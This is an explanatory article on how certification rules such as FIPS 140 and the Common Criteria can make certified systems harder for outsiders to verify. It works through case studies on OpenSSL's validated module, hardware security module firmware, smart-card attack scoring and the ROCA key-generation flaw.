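# Certification requirements that reduce the verifiability of the systems they certify

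## What certification and verifiability are, and how they can conflict

Certification is a formal statement by an authorized body that a product or process meets set requirements. Governments and industries use it where buyers cannot judge safety or security for themselves, as with fire doors, pacemakers, bank cards and voting machines. Verifiability is the extent to which people other than the developer and the certifier can check claims about the system that is actually running. The two often go together, but they conflict when the conditions for getting or keeping a certificate make the product harder for outsiders to check. This can happen, for instance, because repairing the software voids the approval or because a secret design earns a better score. Lawmakers are now drafting approval schemes for AI models, and most of what is known about this side effect comes from older technologies.

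### Why certificates exist, and how they fail

The international standard ISO/IEC 17000 defines certification as "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons" (quoted in Carnahan and Phelps, 2018, *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards institute NIST). The third party is independent of both supplier and buyer. The standard calls a manufacturer's own attestation a supplier's declaration. In a broader sense, certification also includes validation (a public body confirms a laboratory's test results), type approval (a regulator clears a model before units go on sale) and licensing (the state forbids an activity without its permission). The legal differences matter because a vendor without a voluntary certificate can still sell, though to fewer customers, but cannot sell at all without a required licence.

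The economic case for all of these starts with buyers who cannot judge quality. In *Certification and Evaluation*, Anderson and Fuloria retell George Akerlof's example of a town with 100 used cars for sale, 50 of them reliable and worth $2,000 each, and 50 of them "lemons" worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. A buyer might offer the average, $1,500, but no owner of a good car will sell at that price, so the price falls towards $1,000 and nearly every car left on the market is a lemon. An inspector whom buyers trust can make it possible to sell good cars again. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) applies the model to AI systems. In its version, some of the bad systems match the good ones on measured accuracy and fall short only in the quality of their data, so buyers cannot tell them apart using a label that reports only accuracy.

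Certifiers can also see things the public never could. *AI Certification* (2021) borrows the term "Potemkin attributes" for qualities that no outsider can establish without inside information, such as how a company ran its development process. The best argument for letting certifiers work partly in private is that a developer may hand over records it would never publish if the examiner must keep them confidential.

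Anderson and Fuloria point out that a certificate is informative only if it costs a good vendor less than a bad one. Otherwise, the bad vendors buy it. The economist Ben Edelman found this with TRUSTe, a privacy seal for websites. *Economics*, a set of lecture slides by Moore, reproduces figures showing that 5.4 percent of sites with the seal distributed spam or malware, compared with 2.5 percent of all sites. Certification criteria can also be flawed. American standards for high-security locks required resistance to picking for a set time but did not test for "bumping", a quick covert technique that opened most of the locks on the market. Anderson and Fuloria attribute this to the vendors having in effect written the standards.

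Vendors choose and pay the laboratories that test their products under both the Common Criteria, the main international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, and FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules. In *How Certification Systems Fail*, Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) knew of no laboratory that had ever lost its licence, and reported that stricter laboratories complained of losing business. Their main example is a shop terminal for card PINs, advertised as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. An attacker could capture PINs by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a line that carried them unencrypted. The researchers were refused the evaluation report and could not learn which laboratory had done the work. No government body had reviewed the evaluation, although the genuine scheme requires such a review. Banks were citing certification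 in disputes with customers, who had no report to give to their own experts.

Some assessments of certification are less gloomy. In *SoK*, Patel (2026), a former Common Criteria evaluator, sorts the usual failures of an evaluation into nine classes and attributes seven to decisions that a product team could have made differently. Anderson and Fuloria themselves expect certification to work better where the buyer bears the loss, as the owner of a power plant does. *sec-certs* (2023), a sympathetic account that presents an open tool for matching certificates to known vulnerabilities, still notes critical flaws in products certified at high assurance levels. Outside researchers could expose the PIN terminal's flaws because they could obtain a terminal and open it. Any rule that prevents this removes a check on both the certifier and the vendor.

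### Verifiability, with one small program

The developer of a hundred-line password generator writes source code, the text that programmers read. A tool called a compiler turns this into a compiled file of machine instructions. Users normally download only the compiled file.

Inspection means being able to read the system. A reviewer with the source code can see whether the password generator draws its random numbers from a sound source and whether it sends the finished password anywhere. This takes an afternoon for a hundred lines, but it does not scale to large programs. Educated Guesswork's *Why it's hard to trust software, but you mostly have to anyway* estimates that a person reading one line a second would need about a year, without sleep, to read the source code of the Firefox browser.

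Correspondence means being able to show that the program that runs was built from the source code the reviewer read. A dishonest developer could publish clean source code and distribute a file compiled from different code. To check for this, the reviewer compiles the published source and compares the hash of the result with the hash of the developer's download. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and in practice changing even one bit of the file changes the hash.

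Two builds of the same source code often differ for innocent reasons. The compiler may have written the build date or folder into the file. Educated Guesswork describes how Mozilla engineers once reformatted a security library and found that the compiled output had changed, because the code embedded its own line numbers. Reproducible builds remove such accidental differences. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate identical copies, bit for bit. Several independent builders can then publish their hashes, and a user whose download does not match has reason to reject it. A matching hash does not rule out a corrupted compiler that every builder shares. Ken Thompson described a similar danger in a 1984 lecture, which is the starting point for *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli,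 2021).

After seven years of work, more than 95 percent of the roughly 30,000 packages in the development branch of Debian, a version of Linux, could reportedly be built reproducibly. Debian builds its own packages and records how it does so. Where developers build on their own machines, an outsider must first work out which source and tools they used. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) tried to do this automatically for 34,005 packages from four public software registries. Among packages without a signed record of their origin, 52.9 to 87.4 percent of completed rebuilds matched, depending on the registry, even when differences in packaging and other non-executable details were allowed. Many rebuilds never completed, and counting those as failures lowers the rate for npm, the JavaScript registry, to about 27 percent.

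Testing a system requires a copy to run and attack, permission to take it apart, and freedom to publish the results. A tester can, for example, ask a password generator for ten million passwords and look for repeats without seeing the source code.

An AI model fits this scheme imperfectly. Its behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numerical parameters set during training. A model has open weights if anyone can download them, whether or not its training data and code are public. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, object to calling such models "open source" because developers commonly hold back the data. Open weights make correspondence easy to check for anyone who runs the model, because a weight file can be hashed like any other file. They also let outsiders test the model without the developer's permission. They help less with inspection, because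 nobody can read billions of numbers as a programmer reads source code. If the developer releases nothing, outsiders depend on a third-party audit, an examination by a body independent of the developer, with or without official accreditation. An audit may supply the evidence for a certificate or contradict an existing one.

### Four ways a rule can make checking harder

Under a version lock, a certificate covers one exact version of a product, so changing the product can invalidate the certificate or require a new review. For example, a cryptographic library certified at version 2.0 may no longer count as certified once its maintainers release 2.1 with a fix. The lock doesn't stop anyone from reading or testing the code, but it can make the certified version differ from the current public code and make people less likely to act on what testers find.

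A rule gives secrecy credit when it scores a product higher, or treats it more lightly, because its design is not public. This works directly against inspection. For instance, evaluators of a bank-card chip may rate an attack as more difficult if the attacker would need confidential design documents. A vendor who publishes the design then loses part of the score.

A modification ban requires that a product prevent users from changing its software. For example, a radio regulator might require router makers to block firmware that could alter the transmitter's power. The owner of such a device may be unable to install software she compiled herself from source code she has read, and a researcher may be unable to add the instrumentation a test needs.

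The last route is closed evidence, where test reports, or the access needed to test, are restricted to the developer, the certifier and those they approve. Common Criteria evaluations are again an example. The vendor's security claims and a certification report are public, but Patel notes that the laboratory's detailed technical report is not.

### Frozen is not the same as opaque

A version lock can make a system easier to verify. Suppose a certifier approves version 1.0 of the password generator and the developer leaves it unchanged for three years. Reviewers then have only one hash to compare, and a test result from the first year still applies in the third. A product that changes every week is harder to check, even if all its source is public, because the version a reviewer has just finished reading may already be out of use. Rate of change is separate from openness, since an opaque product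 can also change daily or never.

Harm begins when the public code is updated and the certified version is not. Volunteers reading version 1.6 learn little about version 1.0, which hospitals and ministries are still running. A flaw fixed in 1.2 remains in 1.0, and attackers can now read about it. According to Patel, operators of a certified product must then choose between installing the patch, which means giving up the certified version, and staying conformant while running code with a known flaw. Most schemes offer a lighter procedure for minor updates, but Patel says attackers exploit the flaws faster than the procedure can be completed. In a survey by Sun, Li and colleagues (2022), *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?*, one vendor complained that approval covers a single release "which is years old by the time certification is obtained". Asked whether evaluation takes too long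 for the product's life cycle, about 61 percent of the roughly sixty respondents agreed.

### When a vendor leaves a known flaw in place

*Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020), a survey of attacks on embedded devices, observes that vendors may hesitate to improve a certified system because changes break the certification. A small model shows when this hesitation would pay. It is an illustration, with invented numbers, and describes no real vendor. The vendor repairs a flaw only if

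*p* × *D* > *R* + *S*

where *p* is the chance that someone exploits the flaw, *D* the damage to the vendor if that happens, *R* the cost of recertification and *S* the profit on sales lost while waiting for it. The model ignores the engineering work, which is often the cheap part.

Suppose *p* is 10 percent and *D* is $2 million, so the expected loss from doing nothing is $200,000. Recertification costs $150,000 and takes four months, and each month without a certificate costs $50,000 in profit, so the repair costs $350,000 in total. Because this exceeds the expected loss, the vendor doesn't fix the flaw. These figures are plausible, since Sun and colleagues cite an average of $250,000 and six months to a year for a full Common Criteria certification.

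| Situation | Expected loss if unrepaired | Cost of repairing | Vendor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $200,000 | $350,000 | Leave it |
| A researcher publishes the flaw, and *p* rises to 40 percent | $800,000 | $350,000 | Repair |
| A fast review costs $20,000 and takes one month | $200,000 | $70,000 | Repair |
| The old version stays on sale during the review | $200,000 | $150,000 | Repair, but sell the flaw for four more months |

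The vendor does not count customers' losses. If an attack would cost customers another $6 million, the total expected harm is $800,000 and the repair is clearly worth making, but the vendor in the starting case still declines to make it. Anderson and Fuloria state the general principle that if Alice guards a system but Bob pays for its failure, Alice will not work hard enough.

Publication forces the repair in this example, though it does so by making an attack more likely. A version lock with closed evidence is therefore worse than either alone, because the lock makes repairs expensive and the secrecy removes the pressure that would justify paying for them. Under this model, a quick procedure for security patches could undo much of the damage without giving up certification.

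### Telling the rule's effect from the vendor's own choice

The fact that outsiders cannot check a certified product does little to show that certification is the cause. Companies also keep designs secret to hold off competitors, and they neglect reproducible builds because the work is tedious. Much goes unverified in the registries that Solarin and colleagues studied, where no certifier is involved, and according to Educated Guesswork neither Firefox nor Chromium, the open-source base of Google's Chrome, has reproducible builds. Each case of apparent harm therefore requires asking whether the rule caused the loss of verifiability or the vendor would have chosen secrecy anyway.

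Some kinds of evidence show better than others whether a certification requirement makes a system less verifiable. If a vendor sells certified and uncertified editions of the same product, the differences between them are informative. If a regulator changes a rule, anyone can compare products from before and after the change. Cases where developers withdraw code they had already published, or hold back a finished patch while they wait for a review, come close to a direct demonstration. The wording of a rule is weaker evidence, because a clause that rewards secrecy has no effect on a company that was never going to publish. The clause can still affect that company's competitors. For example, a ban on user modification constrains a manufacturer that would have shipped open firmware, even if all the others would have locked theirs anyway.

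## Cryptographic modules under FIPS 140

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data, sign it and generate keys. Its effect on verifiability is fairly easy to see because one of the best-known validated modules comes from OpenSSL, an open-source project whose library protects a large share of internet traffic. OpenSSL publishes its code, flaws and fixes, so anyone can compare the validated version with the current one.

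### From module to certificate

NIST and the Canadian government announced the Cryptographic Module Validation Program in 1995. Before then, each government office assessed encryption products itself, and vendors had to satisfy every one, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2024). US federal agencies must now use validated modules wherever they use cryptography to protect sensitive information. Canada recommends that its departments do the same.

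The vendor first draws a boundary around the part of the product that the validation will cover. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in Cryptography Engineering's *OpenSSL and NSS are FIPS 140 certified. Is the Internet safe now?*, describes the original hardware boundary as a metal enclosure, with readable data entering at one port and encrypted data leaving by another. A software vendor has to imagine a similar enclosure around all or part of a library. The application that calls the library and the people who hold the keys are outside the boundary.

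Testers then give the module inputs for each approved algorithm and compare its outputs with known answers, so a library with a wrong constant in its encryption routine should fail. An accredited private laboratory also checks the module against requirements in eleven areas, which grow stricter over four security levels. According to NIST's *Process from Vendor to Validation*, two reviewers at the validation program read the laboratory's submission and send it questions until they have no more.

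The certificate covers named versions of the module, normally for five years. The vendor also publishes a security policy, which describes the module and how to operate it in its approved mode. The full test report is not public. Under NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025), even a laboratory that takes over a module from another must get the earlier report from the vendor.

Green credits the process with catching "genuinely dumb bugs" and with keeping vendors to approved algorithms. He doesn't expect it to find subtle attacks, such as those that exploit small timing differences, and he says it is no substitute for a rigorous code review. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), an otherwise critical blog post, argues that the program drove a generation of worthless encryption products off the market. Of the more than 5,000 modules validated since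 the program began, more than 1,000 are now active, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), a web page the agency still updates.

### Waiting for approval

A submission waits until the laboratory has paid NIST's fee and a reviewer is free, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*. The list had 201 entries on 8 September 2026 (sec-certs, *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot*, 2026). One Intel module was on it for at least 341 days, 250 of them waiting for its review to begin (sec-certs, *FIPS 140 MIP entry*).

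The list shows only part of the delay, because laboratory work comes first. Hurst (2026) notes in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* that OpenSSL released version 3.5 in April 2025 and received a certificate for that series in November 2026, about 19 months later. The module for Go, Google's programming language, was validated faster. Its maintainers shipped the code by February 2026, and its certificate expires on 12 November 2031, so assuming the usual five-year term, NIST issued it about nine months after the release. In Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026), the maintainers reported that they had finished the algorithm and functional tests but could not submit the module because NIST had questions about its source of randomness. They added that the relevant test procedures did not appear to be public.

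Validation delays matter most when everyone needs new algorithms at once. Governments want to replace the public-key methods that a quantum computer could break. OpenSSL 3.5 included two of the replacements, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. In December 2026 Hurst found that only 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered either algorithm. Browsers were already using post-quantum key agreement, but customers who need validated modules had few post-quantum options.

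The move from FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3 caused its own gap. NIST began validating modules against FIPS 140-3 in September 2020 and moved the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to a historical list on 21 September 2026. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) discusses this mainly as a purchasing problem. The modules keep working, but federal agencies "should not include" them in new procurements, according to the program, as quoted in Allison's *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*. Two of OpenSSL's three certificates ended on 21 September. The third, for version 3.1.2 from 2023, remained the project's only active certificate until November.

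### OpenSSL's public source and frozen copy

OpenSSL distributed its early validated module, the FIPS Object Module, as source code that users compiled themselves. FIPS 140 therefore does not require vendors to keep their designs secret.

According to the OpenSSL wiki's *FIPS Warnings and Cautions*, users had to take that source from a CD sent by post, even though the file on OpenSSL's website was identical bit for bit. A matching hash, which an outsider would use to confirm that the files were the same, did not satisfy the rules. Users also could not change anything in the file. The wiki warns that the module is "necessarily less secure" than an ordinary OpenSSL release of the same age or newer, and advises using it only where a policy requires it.

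On 7 November 2007, Geoff Lowe of the Secure Computing Corporation reported an error in the module's random number generator. Programs use these numbers to make keys, so an attacker who can predict them may be able to work out the keys. According to *When Worlds Collide* (Proffitt 2007), the developers wrote a one-line fix in 15 minutes and then learned that approval could take four to six months. The faulty line was inside an "algorithm boundary", the smaller boundary that FIPS 140-2 required around each algorithm. Changes there needed more review than changes elsewhere in the module.

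A second bug was in a self-test that FIPS 140-2 required. It posed no danger to users, but program officials wanted both bugs corrected together. *Flaws in OpenSSL FIPS Object Module* (Metzger, 2007) passed on to other cryptographers a notice from Steve Marquess of the Open Source Software Institute, who was handling the validation. Marquess explained that the developers could work around the dangerous bug from outside the algorithm boundary, but not the harmless one.

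On 29 November, 22 days after Lowe's report, the team published two unofficial fixes as text that users could paste into their own copies. One corrected the faulty line and the other worked around it from outside. Neither had approval, so a module with either fix was safer but could no longer be called validated. The program then declared the random number generator non-compliant. Since nearly all cryptographic software needs random numbers, this effectively revoked the whole module's validation. Proffitt reports that the program promised to hurry the new version through, which Marquess took to mean about a week of work.

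The version lock clearly caused the delay, because the repair existed on the first day. The effect on disclosure may have been worse. John Weathersby, who ran the institute, told Proffitt that another vendor had earlier found a bug in validated open-source code and kept quiet about it for months while the fix went through approval. This is one man's account of an unnamed company, but the incentive to stay quiet is clear. OpenSSL published its flaw, and its users lost their validated status within days. A vendor of closed software who found the same flaw could have kept the certificate by saying nothing until a new version had passed. Marquess did not resent the reviewers, who numbered six at the time. He thought they were trying to do the right thing under rules that suited proprietary development better.

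By 2015, money was a problem as well as time. *End of the line for the OpenSSL FIPS Object Module?* (Marquess, 2015) announced that OpenSSL could no longer add new platforms to the certificate for version 2.0 of the module. This also ruined the "already marginal economics" of a planned successor. Marquess warned that the certificate might be the last for a collaborative open-source module, but OpenSSL later obtained certificates for its 3.0, 3.1 and 3.5 series, and the Go module has one too.

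Version 2.0 also contained a random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, that did not work. The generator was a NIST standard, but in 2007 two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever had picked its constants could have kept a secret that made its output predictable. After press reports in 2013 suggested that the US National Security Agency had arranged this, NIST advised against using it. That December Marquess announced that OpenSSL's implementation failed whenever a program tried to use it, which meant that nobody could have been relying on it. The fix was trivial, but OpenSSL chose not to make it because changing a validated module was expensive and the project preferred to remove the algorithm altogether. Leaving the code unchanged happened to protect users, because the broken generator could not leak their keys. But validation had approved a feature that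 did not work, and the developers then had good reason not to fix it.

### Counting the flaws inside the boundary

These episodes do not show how often a version lock leaves users with a real flaw. OpenSSL's public table *CVEs and the FIPS provider* lists the vulnerabilities OpenSSL has announced since version 3.0.0 and whether each affects the validated code. In August 2026 it listed 87 vulnerabilities, of which nine affected the validated code, 77 did not, and one was marked "maybe".

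These numbers support the program's defenders. Since version 3.0, OpenSSL has kept the code for validation in a separate component, the FIPS provider, so a customer can usually update the rest of the library without changing the provider. That is enough to fix almost nine in ten flaws. The count is slightly generous, because three of the 77 flaws fall outside only because of what NIST had validated. Two affect types of processor that the certificate doesn't cover, and one affects a version that was never validated. Hurst adds that a manufacturer may have built OpenSSL into its own program, in which case updating the copy on the host computer doesn't fix that program.

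One of the nine flaws, CVE-2024-13176, is inside the boundary. OpenSSL's code for ECDSA, a common digital signature method, took slightly different amounts of time depending on secret values. An attacker who can measure the time precisely enough may learn something about the private key. OpenSSL fixed this in version 3.1.8, among others, but the validated versions were 3.0.8, 3.0.9 and 3.1.2. It advises users of those versions to avoid making ECDSA signatures with the module where an attacker could be running in the same data centre. A company that rents servers from a public cloud can hardly follow that advice, since it doesn't choose who else uses the data centre. The fix was already public when version 3.5 came out in April 2025, so users who depended on OpenSSL's own certificates waited at least 19 months for a validated version that contained it.

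OpenSSL found six of the nine flaws after it released version 3.1.2. One affects only the newer 3.6 module. The other five are these:

| Flaw | What goes wrong | First fixed release in the 3.1 series | Workaround for the validated module |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-6237 | Checking a very large public key can take a long time | 3.1.5 | Reject oversized keys first |
| CVE-2024-4603 | Checking a public key can take a long time | 3.1.6 | Reject oversized keys first |
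| CVE-2024-13176 | Signature timing depends on secrets | 3.1.8 | Avoid ECDSA where an attacker may share the data centre |
| CVE-2026-31790 | A form of RSA key exchange may leak leftover memory | None listed | Validate the other party's key first |
| CVE-2026-42770 | The module checks the other party's key against the wrong value in one form of Diffie–Hellman key exchange | None listed | Compare both parties' parameters first |

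OpenSSL fixed the two flaws from 2026 in release series both older and newer than 3.1, so version 3.1.2 very probably has them. Most of the workarounds are easy for a programmer who knows about them. But they move the repair from one library into every application that uses it, so an outsider must check each application to know whether a system is safe.

The November 2026 certificate cleared this backlog. It covers version 3.5.9, which came after the fixes for all five flaws. OpenSSL first submitted 3.5.4, which lacked the two 2026 fixes, so the project evidently switched to newer code before the validation finished.

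### A count of modules that never changed

Most vendors publish nothing like OpenSSL's table. To try to get a view of the whole program, Hurst assembled the FIPS 140-3 Corpus, a searchable collection of certificate records, security policies and firmware versions. In *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code*, a post on his blog Unmitigated Risk, he reports that 324 of 415 validated modules, or 78 percent, had no recorded public update after their first validation. He concludes that customers end up with old software they cannot patch.

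The count does not support so strong a conclusion. Many FIPS 140-3 certificates are only a year or two old, and a module without known flaws in its boundary needs no security update. A vendor may also obtain a new certificate for a repaired version, leaving the old record unchanged, or send customers a patch that never goes through validation. Hurst acknowledges in Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins* that certification records cannot show whether a vendor has applied later fixes to its own copy of an open-source component. (He discloses that he advises Binarly, a firmware security company whose research he cites there.) The corpus also contains no uncertified products for comparison, so it cannot be used to measure how much the rule slows vendors down.

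The figure does fit vendors' incentives. Peter Hesse, commenting on Hurst's post, wrote that changing the code puts a vendor "back in line" for an expensive validation, so leaving the bug alone is cheaper. His explanation matches the earlier model of how vendors decide whether to repair a flaw. Testing it would require a dated list of flaws and fixes for each module, which closed-source vendors rarely provide.

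### Self-tests and machine-checked code

A formally verified library comes with a computer-checked mathematical proof that its code meets a specification. The specification is usually much shorter than the code, so an outsider can read a few pages, rerun the proof checker and learn more than from weeks of reading the source code. If FIPS 140 discourages such libraries, it works against one of the best forms of inspection.

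Protzenko and Spitters (2024), in *Modernizing FIPS for safe languages and verified libraries*, argue that FIPS 140 certification makes cryptographic modules harder to verify. They criticize the self-hashing rule, which requires a module to compute a hash of its own machine code and compare it with a stored value. They point out that an attacker who can alter the library can also alter the stored value, and that modern operating systems already check the signatures on libraries before loading them. The rule is also awkward for Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors such as reading past the end of a buffer. Rust gives a program no direct access to its own machine code, so a developer must write the self-hash in C or in a mode of Rust that switches off some of the language's protections. Protzenko and Spitters have also heard of firmware developers who wrote their own loading mechanism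 just to put a boundary around the cryptographic part, which gives attackers more code to target.

Protzenko and Spitters' second complaint is about the tests that the module must run on itself at start-up. They call the known answers behind these tests "incredibly useful" but see little reason to check them again on every start. They cite an Oracle report that the tests slowed booting by up to 9 percent, and an internal Microsoft analysis that found a delay of up to 60 milliseconds each time certain programs started.

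The tests can also complicate the code they are meant to protect. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, has described adapting OpenSSL 3.0 for FIPS 140-3. Some signature methods use fresh random numbers each time, so their output can't be checked against a fixed answer. Red Hat's engineers had to add a way to make these methods predictable during a test without weakening them in ordinary use. Red Hat's copy of OpenSSL carried more than 60 patches, many of them unrelated to FIPS, so a person who reads only OpenSSL's original source has not read the code that Red Hat submits. 808bits describes a case in which the FIPS self-tests caused a flaw that made a certified YubiKey, a small hardware device for logging in, weaker than the consumer model, though this was a single fault in one product.

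Manual code review is the third burden. Protzenko and Spitters say that laboratories have wide discretion over it, so developers of unusual code must choose a laboratory carefully. Verified libraries often consist of code that a tool generated from a specification, and nobody would normally read that code line by line. Protzenko and Spitters suggest that reviewers examine the specification, the theorem and the tool instead. They also suggest that NIST replace self-hashing and start-up tests with a signature that the operating system checks.

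Theirs is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from private conversations. It gives no example of a verified library whose developers gave up on certification. The Go module also counts against part of the argument, since Go is memory-safe and its module now has an active certificate. That certificate does not show how a laboratory would treat a library proved correct from end to end.

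### The certificate authorities' 96 hours

Certificate authorities vouch for websites by signing digital certificates, which browsers check before showing a connection as secure. A thief with an authority's signing key could impersonate any site, so authorities keep these keys in hardware security modules, devices that sign on request but don't release the key.

In May 2016 Josh Aas, head of the group behind the free certificate authority Let's Encrypt, noticed that two industry rules seemed to conflict. *HSM FIPS validation and critical vulnerabilities* (Aas 2016) quotes both. One required certificate authorities to keep their keys in a device validated to FIPS 140 level 3 or higher, or to an equivalent Common Criteria standard. The other required them to act on a critical vulnerability within 96 hours. If the latest validated firmware had a critical vulnerability that only newer, unvalidated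 firmware fixed, an authority would apparently have to break one of the rules.

The only way out Aas saw was for an authority to document why the flaw needed no repair, for instance because other controls kept attackers away from the device. He objected that the same excuse would serve for almost any machine not directly on the internet. The rule he quoted also allowed an authority that could not fix the flaw in time to adopt a plan to mitigate it, so the conflict, which was hypothetical, was less absolute than he made it sound. But either option would have left the flawed firmware running until a new validation came through.

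Outsiders could do little about such a flaw, because vendors of hardware security modules seldom release their firmware. Hurst says the images that are available are often encrypted or obfuscated. FIPS 140 doesn't require this, as OpenSSL's public module shows, so the secrecy is the vendors' choice. The version lock makes that secrecy more harmful to customers, who can neither look for the flaw nor build a corrected version. Hurst still sees good reason to require the devices. He cites the Storm-0558 attack, in which intruders obtained a Microsoft signing key that had leaked from its isolated environment and used it to get into customers' email. A device that never releases the key would have made that much harder.

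### NIST's faster routes

NIST has created shorter procedures for some changes. Its 2025 manual lists twelve kinds of submission. A vendor whose changes do not affect security can use a light review. A vendor that changes less than 30 percent of a module's security features can submit an update instead of seeking a full validation, with the percentage measured separately for algorithms, services, self-tests and a few other categories. To shorten the queue, NIST has also issued interim certificates that last two years. For these, it relies more on the laboratory and checks less itself.

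Another procedure covers published vulnerabilities. The vendor changes only what is needed to fix the flaw, and the laboratory tests the affected requirements and runs regression tests to check that the fix has not broken anything. For the most part, the vendor can ignore guidance that NIST has issued since the original submission. This would have helped OpenSSL in 2007, when the program required a second correction before it would approve the first.

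Once NIST approves the repaired version of a module, the old one comes off the certificate and is, according to the manual, "in essence, Revoked". The vendor can avoid this by showing that instructions in the security policy are enough to contain the flaw. Removing a dangerous version makes sense and may push customers to install the repair. But a vendor who reports a flaw takes validated status away from every customer still running the old version, which would not happen if the vendor stayed silent.

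NIST acknowledges a separate problem, the queue for reviews. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues) says that reviews have "struggled to keep pace" with the number of modules and the speed of software releases. The project it describes, whose partners include Apple, Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft, has developed a structured format for test evidence, a protocol for submitting it and a demonstration server to receive it. NIST's *New Publication* invited comments on the draft guide until 1 June 2026. If the system comes into regular use, it could shorten the wait for a reviewer, which took up most of the Intel module's 341 days. A vendor would still need a new approval for each repaired version before customers could count it as validated.

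## Smart cards and security chips under the Common Criteria

The chip in a bank card, passport or login key has to protect a secret even from someone who holds the chip and can take it apart. Chip makers rarely publish their designs, so governments and banks rely on evaluations under the Common Criteria. Under the rules for smart cards, a chip earns points for the secrecy of its design.

### What a chip certificate covers

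An evaluation starts from a security target, a document in which the vendor sets the boundary of the evaluation and lists its security claims. An accredited laboratory examines the product against this document, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. According to Patel, more than thirty countries recognize these certificates. The result of an evaluation depends heavily on the boundary. For example, *sec-certs* cites a network camera that passed on the assumption that attackers could never connect a device to its local network.

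Evaluation assurance levels run from EAL1 to EAL7, with more scrutiny and cost at higher levels. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski et al., 2024) counted 5,394 certificates in November 2023. About a third were for smart cards, nearly all of them at EAL4 or above. For a chip, the grade for vulnerability analysis matters more than the EAL. In the draft European standard *prEN 50764:2026* (iTeh Standards, 2026), the grade AVA_VAN.4 corresponds to attackers of "moderate" potential and AVA_VAN.5, the top grade, to attackers of "high" potential.

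Card makers usually build on an already certified chip. They add an operating system and applications, and their laboratory reuses the results of the chip's evaluation. This saves work, but a flaw in one chip can affect dozens of certified products.

### Scoring one attack twice

The European Union's version of the scheme takes its scoring rules from *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A laboratory looks for the easiest attack that works and gives it points for two phases. Identification is devising the attack and showing that it succeeds. Exploitation is repeating it on another card, by someone who has the first attacker's instructions. If the two scores add up to 31 or more, the chip counts as resistant to attackers of high potential, while a total of 25 to 30 counts as resistance to attackers of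 moderate potential.

In a hypothetical attack, someone fires a laser at one spot on a chip during a calculation so that the faulty result reveals the key. The attacker needs the design to know where to aim. The table gives the points for identification first, then for exploitation.

| Factor | Assumption | Public design | Confidential design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over a month to devise, under a week to repeat | 5 + 4 | 5 + 4 |
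| Expertise | An expert in both phases | 5 + 4 | 5 + 4 |
| Equipment | Specialized, such as a laser workstation | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 |
| Access to chips | Fewer than ten samples | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public, or "critical" | 0 + 0 | 6 + 0 |
| Total | | 25 | 31 |
| Rating | | Moderate | High |

The chip passes at AVA_VAN.5 with a confidential design but would fail with a public one. Its design is rated "critical", which means that only teams with a strict need to know can see it, on protected premises. That rating adds six points, whereas a design that the maker shares under a non-disclosure agreement adds only two, which would leave this chip at 27. The six points count only once because the second attacker works from the first one's instructions and no longer needs the design.

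These points come from the February 2025 text of version 2. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), the web page for the document, lists a final version 2, dated 16 December 2025, as the applicable version.

The example is deliberately close to the threshold. If a chip's weakest point scored 31 without credit for secrecy, its maker could publish the design and keep the rating. A maker could also earn the missing points with better protection. If repeating the laser attack took more than a month and each phase used up ten or more chips, the public design would score 32. The rule therefore allows open designs but requires them to have stronger physical defences than secret ones for the same grade.

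Disclosing the design lowers the score only if the disclosure goes beyond authorized laboratories and certification bodies, because ENISA's rules exclude sharing with them from the classification. The credit also depends on the design staying secret. If someone leaked it a year after certification, the same attack would score 25, even though the chip had not changed.

An attack that doesn't require the design gets no points for secrecy in either case. Outside researchers found both of the best-known flaws in certified Infineon chips without needing the design.

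### ROCA: weak keys from a shortcut

An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who can recover the primes has the private key. Infineon, a German company that is among the largest makers of security chips, supplied a software library that generated these primes on the chip. As Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), in *ROCA*, reported, its primes had a recognizable structure. Each had the form

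*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*)

where *M* is the product of the first few dozen primes, and *k* and *a* are random. The shortcut guarantees that no small prime divides *p*, which spares a slow chip a good deal of testing. But it also rules out most of the primes the chip could have chosen.

For example, let *M* be 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. An ordinary large prime can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210, but the powers of 65537 leave only 12. With dozens of primes in *M*, the powers of 65537 leave only a tiny share of the possible remainders, and an attacker can search the remaining candidates using a method devised by the mathematician Don Coppersmith. The product of two such primes has the same pattern, so a quick test of the public key shows whether it is weak.

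*The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), by Nemec and colleagues, estimates that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices. An attacker can factor a vulnerable key without touching the card, and the paper puts the cost in rented computing at $40 to $80 for a 1,024-bit key and $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange soon suggested that graphics cards might reduce the cost for a 2,048-bit key to about $2,000 in energy, according to Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017).

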